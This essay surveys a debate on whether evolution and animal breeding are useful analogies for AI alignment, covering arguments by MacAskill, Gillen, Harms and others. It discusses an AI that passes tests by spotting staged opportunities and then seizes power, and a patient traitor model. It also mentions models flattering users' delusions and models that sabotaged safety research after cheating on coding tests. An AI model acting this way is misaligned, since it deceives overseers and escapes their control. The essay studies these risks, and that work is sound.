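The essay argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding because it adjusts every weight on every example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear. A language model can also explain at length what people want from a companion, a concept that a dog's genome can't contain. Carlsmith similarly argues that because developers begin by training models on a vast amount of human writing, the models need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' goals. Both accept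 that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

Breeders also choose what to reward, but parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. A child may enjoy humiliating somebody, and parents can only work against that feeling. Developers can leave such rewards out of training, but they may add other bad ones. The essay mentions models that agree with a user's delusions partly because developers also trained them to be enjoyable to talk to.

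A MIRI staff member doubted that breeding is as reassuring as it looks, pointing to tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but left them bright orange to human eyes, because nothing in the process penalized that. Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing trouble. Similarly, tests can shape the behaviour they measure while leaving everything else free to vary, and an AI can vary in far more ways than a dog can.

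A critic replied that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions rather than picking at random among all the networks that would pass the tests. Developers can also supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The critic also thinks AI is extremely dangerous, and sees the hard part as knowing which examples would lead to the right behaviour in other situations. The MIRI staff member thought that nobody knows how to choose those examples.

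### Testing for great power

One defender of the evolution analogy argued that comparing AI training to animal breeding misses the most dangerous step, because breeders see their animals in the conditions where the animals will live. An AI that now answers questions may one day be able to evade control and act without human permission, a change comparable to the human move from foraging to modern technology.

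No test can safely reproduce that step. You could tell a man that he was emperor of the galaxy to see how he would behave, but he wouldn't believe you. You could test a general's loyalty by giving him one battalion at a time, but a patient traitor would behave well until he had enough battalions to win.

Christiano's answer to the general problem is that current methods don't require one enormous leap. Developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable, and use systems almost as capable to help supervise it. This makes each step smaller, and a trustworthy supervisor might catch what humans would miss. But there is still a first time when a group of AIs could take power, however gradually their abilities have grown.

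The value of running many staged tests depends on why they fail. Suppose an AI would seize power if it had a real chance, but recognizes a staged chance nine times in ten. If its failures to recognize a test are independent, 20 different tests have an 88% chance of catching it, but if it recognizes them all by the same clue, 20 tests are hardly better than one. Dog breeders don't have this problem, because dogs don't change their behaviour on suspicion that they are being bred.

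### MacAskill's criticisms and Gillen's reply

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill said he thought the evolution analogy was a good way to show the public that an AI trained for one thing may pursue another in new conditions, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He wrote that evolution was not in any meaningful sense trying to produce beings that would maximize their fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to build AIs that still pursue the intended goals in such environments.

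He also listed things that developers can do and evolution could not. They can:

- observe an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail;
- shape an individual mind in detail during training, instead of choosing among randomly varied genomes;
- use interpretability tools to look inside the model, at least partly;
- train against a general desire to gain power or make copies of itself, which evolution often rewarded.

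Pope similarly argues that methods such as gradient descent, which use the network's internal workings to calculate each change, control the result better than trial and error from outside. He says this is true even if the people using them don't know how the network functions.

Jeremy Gillen, who defended the book's argument, replied that MacAskill had misunderstood the analogy's role in it. In Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution and several examples from AI to support only one premise, that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book then adds that some complications are hard to detect and hard to fix, and that some may appear only after an AI has thought and learned a great deal, changed itself, or built other AIs. It concludes from these premises that nobody can remove all the complications with anything like today's understanding.

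On this reading, MacAskill's list concerns whether developers can detect and fix problems, and does not address the first premise. Gillen thought the strange behaviour of existing models showed that current methods are not good at detecting or fixing problems. He also complained that MacAskill had ignored the delayed complications, which the book's conclusion depends on.

Gillen described the first premise as a claim about a single training run. A critic answered that MacAskill's points could apply to a single run too, and that the book doesn't carefully separate one run from the whole process of developing an AI. Gillen explained that by a single run he meant gradient descent on a set of examples, with no humans looking at the results and making adjustments. The critic then asked why the book doesn't explain what this implies for real development, where people do look and adjust. Gillen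 thought readers could work that out for themselves if they accepted that problems are hard to see in behaviour and that fixes often fail in new situations.

Gillen seems right about the structure of the argument, but his defence also reduces what evolution contributes to it. The book's confidence rests mostly on the claim that developers will fail to find and fix the problems. Evolution can't support that claim, because evolution involved no attempt to find problems. The evidence has to come from people's attempts to correct AI systems.

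In *Max Harms's Shortform*, MIRI researcher Max Harms agrees with MacAskill that the analogy is useful but limited, and that evolution wasn't trying to produce fitness-seekers for new environments. He attributes much of the remaining disagreement to different expectations about how competent people will be. A developer may have all the tools on MacAskill's list but use them badly or in a hurry.

### The case for dropping the analogy

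*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that such comparisons are outdated because there is now direct evidence about AI. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so that is a reasonable first guess for the next war. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war in Ukraine has had fewer than a million, because there is direct evidence about that war. Similarly, evolution might have been part of a reasonable best guess about AI in 2005, but by 2026 researchers can train models by almost any method they like and observe how the models behave in unfamiliar situations. According to the essay, this evidence may be poor, but it is far better than the analogy.

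The essay also argues that evolution had a much harder task than AI developers do. It could select only a genome, which would have to make everyone who carried it care about an abstract goal, whatever they experienced while growing up. That may be impossible for any genome of reasonable size, though some people do become devoted to abstract goals. Evolution's failure might therefore show that developers can't align an AI merely by choosing its architecture and a few training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

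Another critic asked whether evolution had ever helped anyone predict how neural networks behave, apart from predicting doom. A defender offered several parallels. Species adapted too closely to one niche do badly elsewhere, as networks can when they fit their training data too closely. Species moved to a new environment lose structures they no longer need, much as networks trained on a second task often forget the first. The critic replied that people had drawn these parallels only after discovering how networks behaved. The critic thought the brain was a better analogy because ideas about it had inspired successful designs, such as the networks that process images.

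The most direct answer to the essay came from the reader who had restated the argument it criticizes as a general one, that a good training score doesn't show how a network achieves it. This reader regarded evolution as one piece of evidence for that argument, perhaps the central example, but not as a separate argument. The differences between genomes and weights then matter less, because the general argument was never that evolution and training work in the same way. Another reader agreed that human learning was a better comparison than evolution, but thought that experiments on language models were better still.

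Direct evidence from AI models doesn't settle the matter in the optimists' favour. The same methods have produced models that usually follow instructions and models that sabotaged safety research after learning to cheat on coding tests. People could also still switch off and retrain these models. Humans are the only known agents that came to understand the process that shaped them and then became powerful enough to remake their world, though evolution shaped them very differently from the way training shapes AI.
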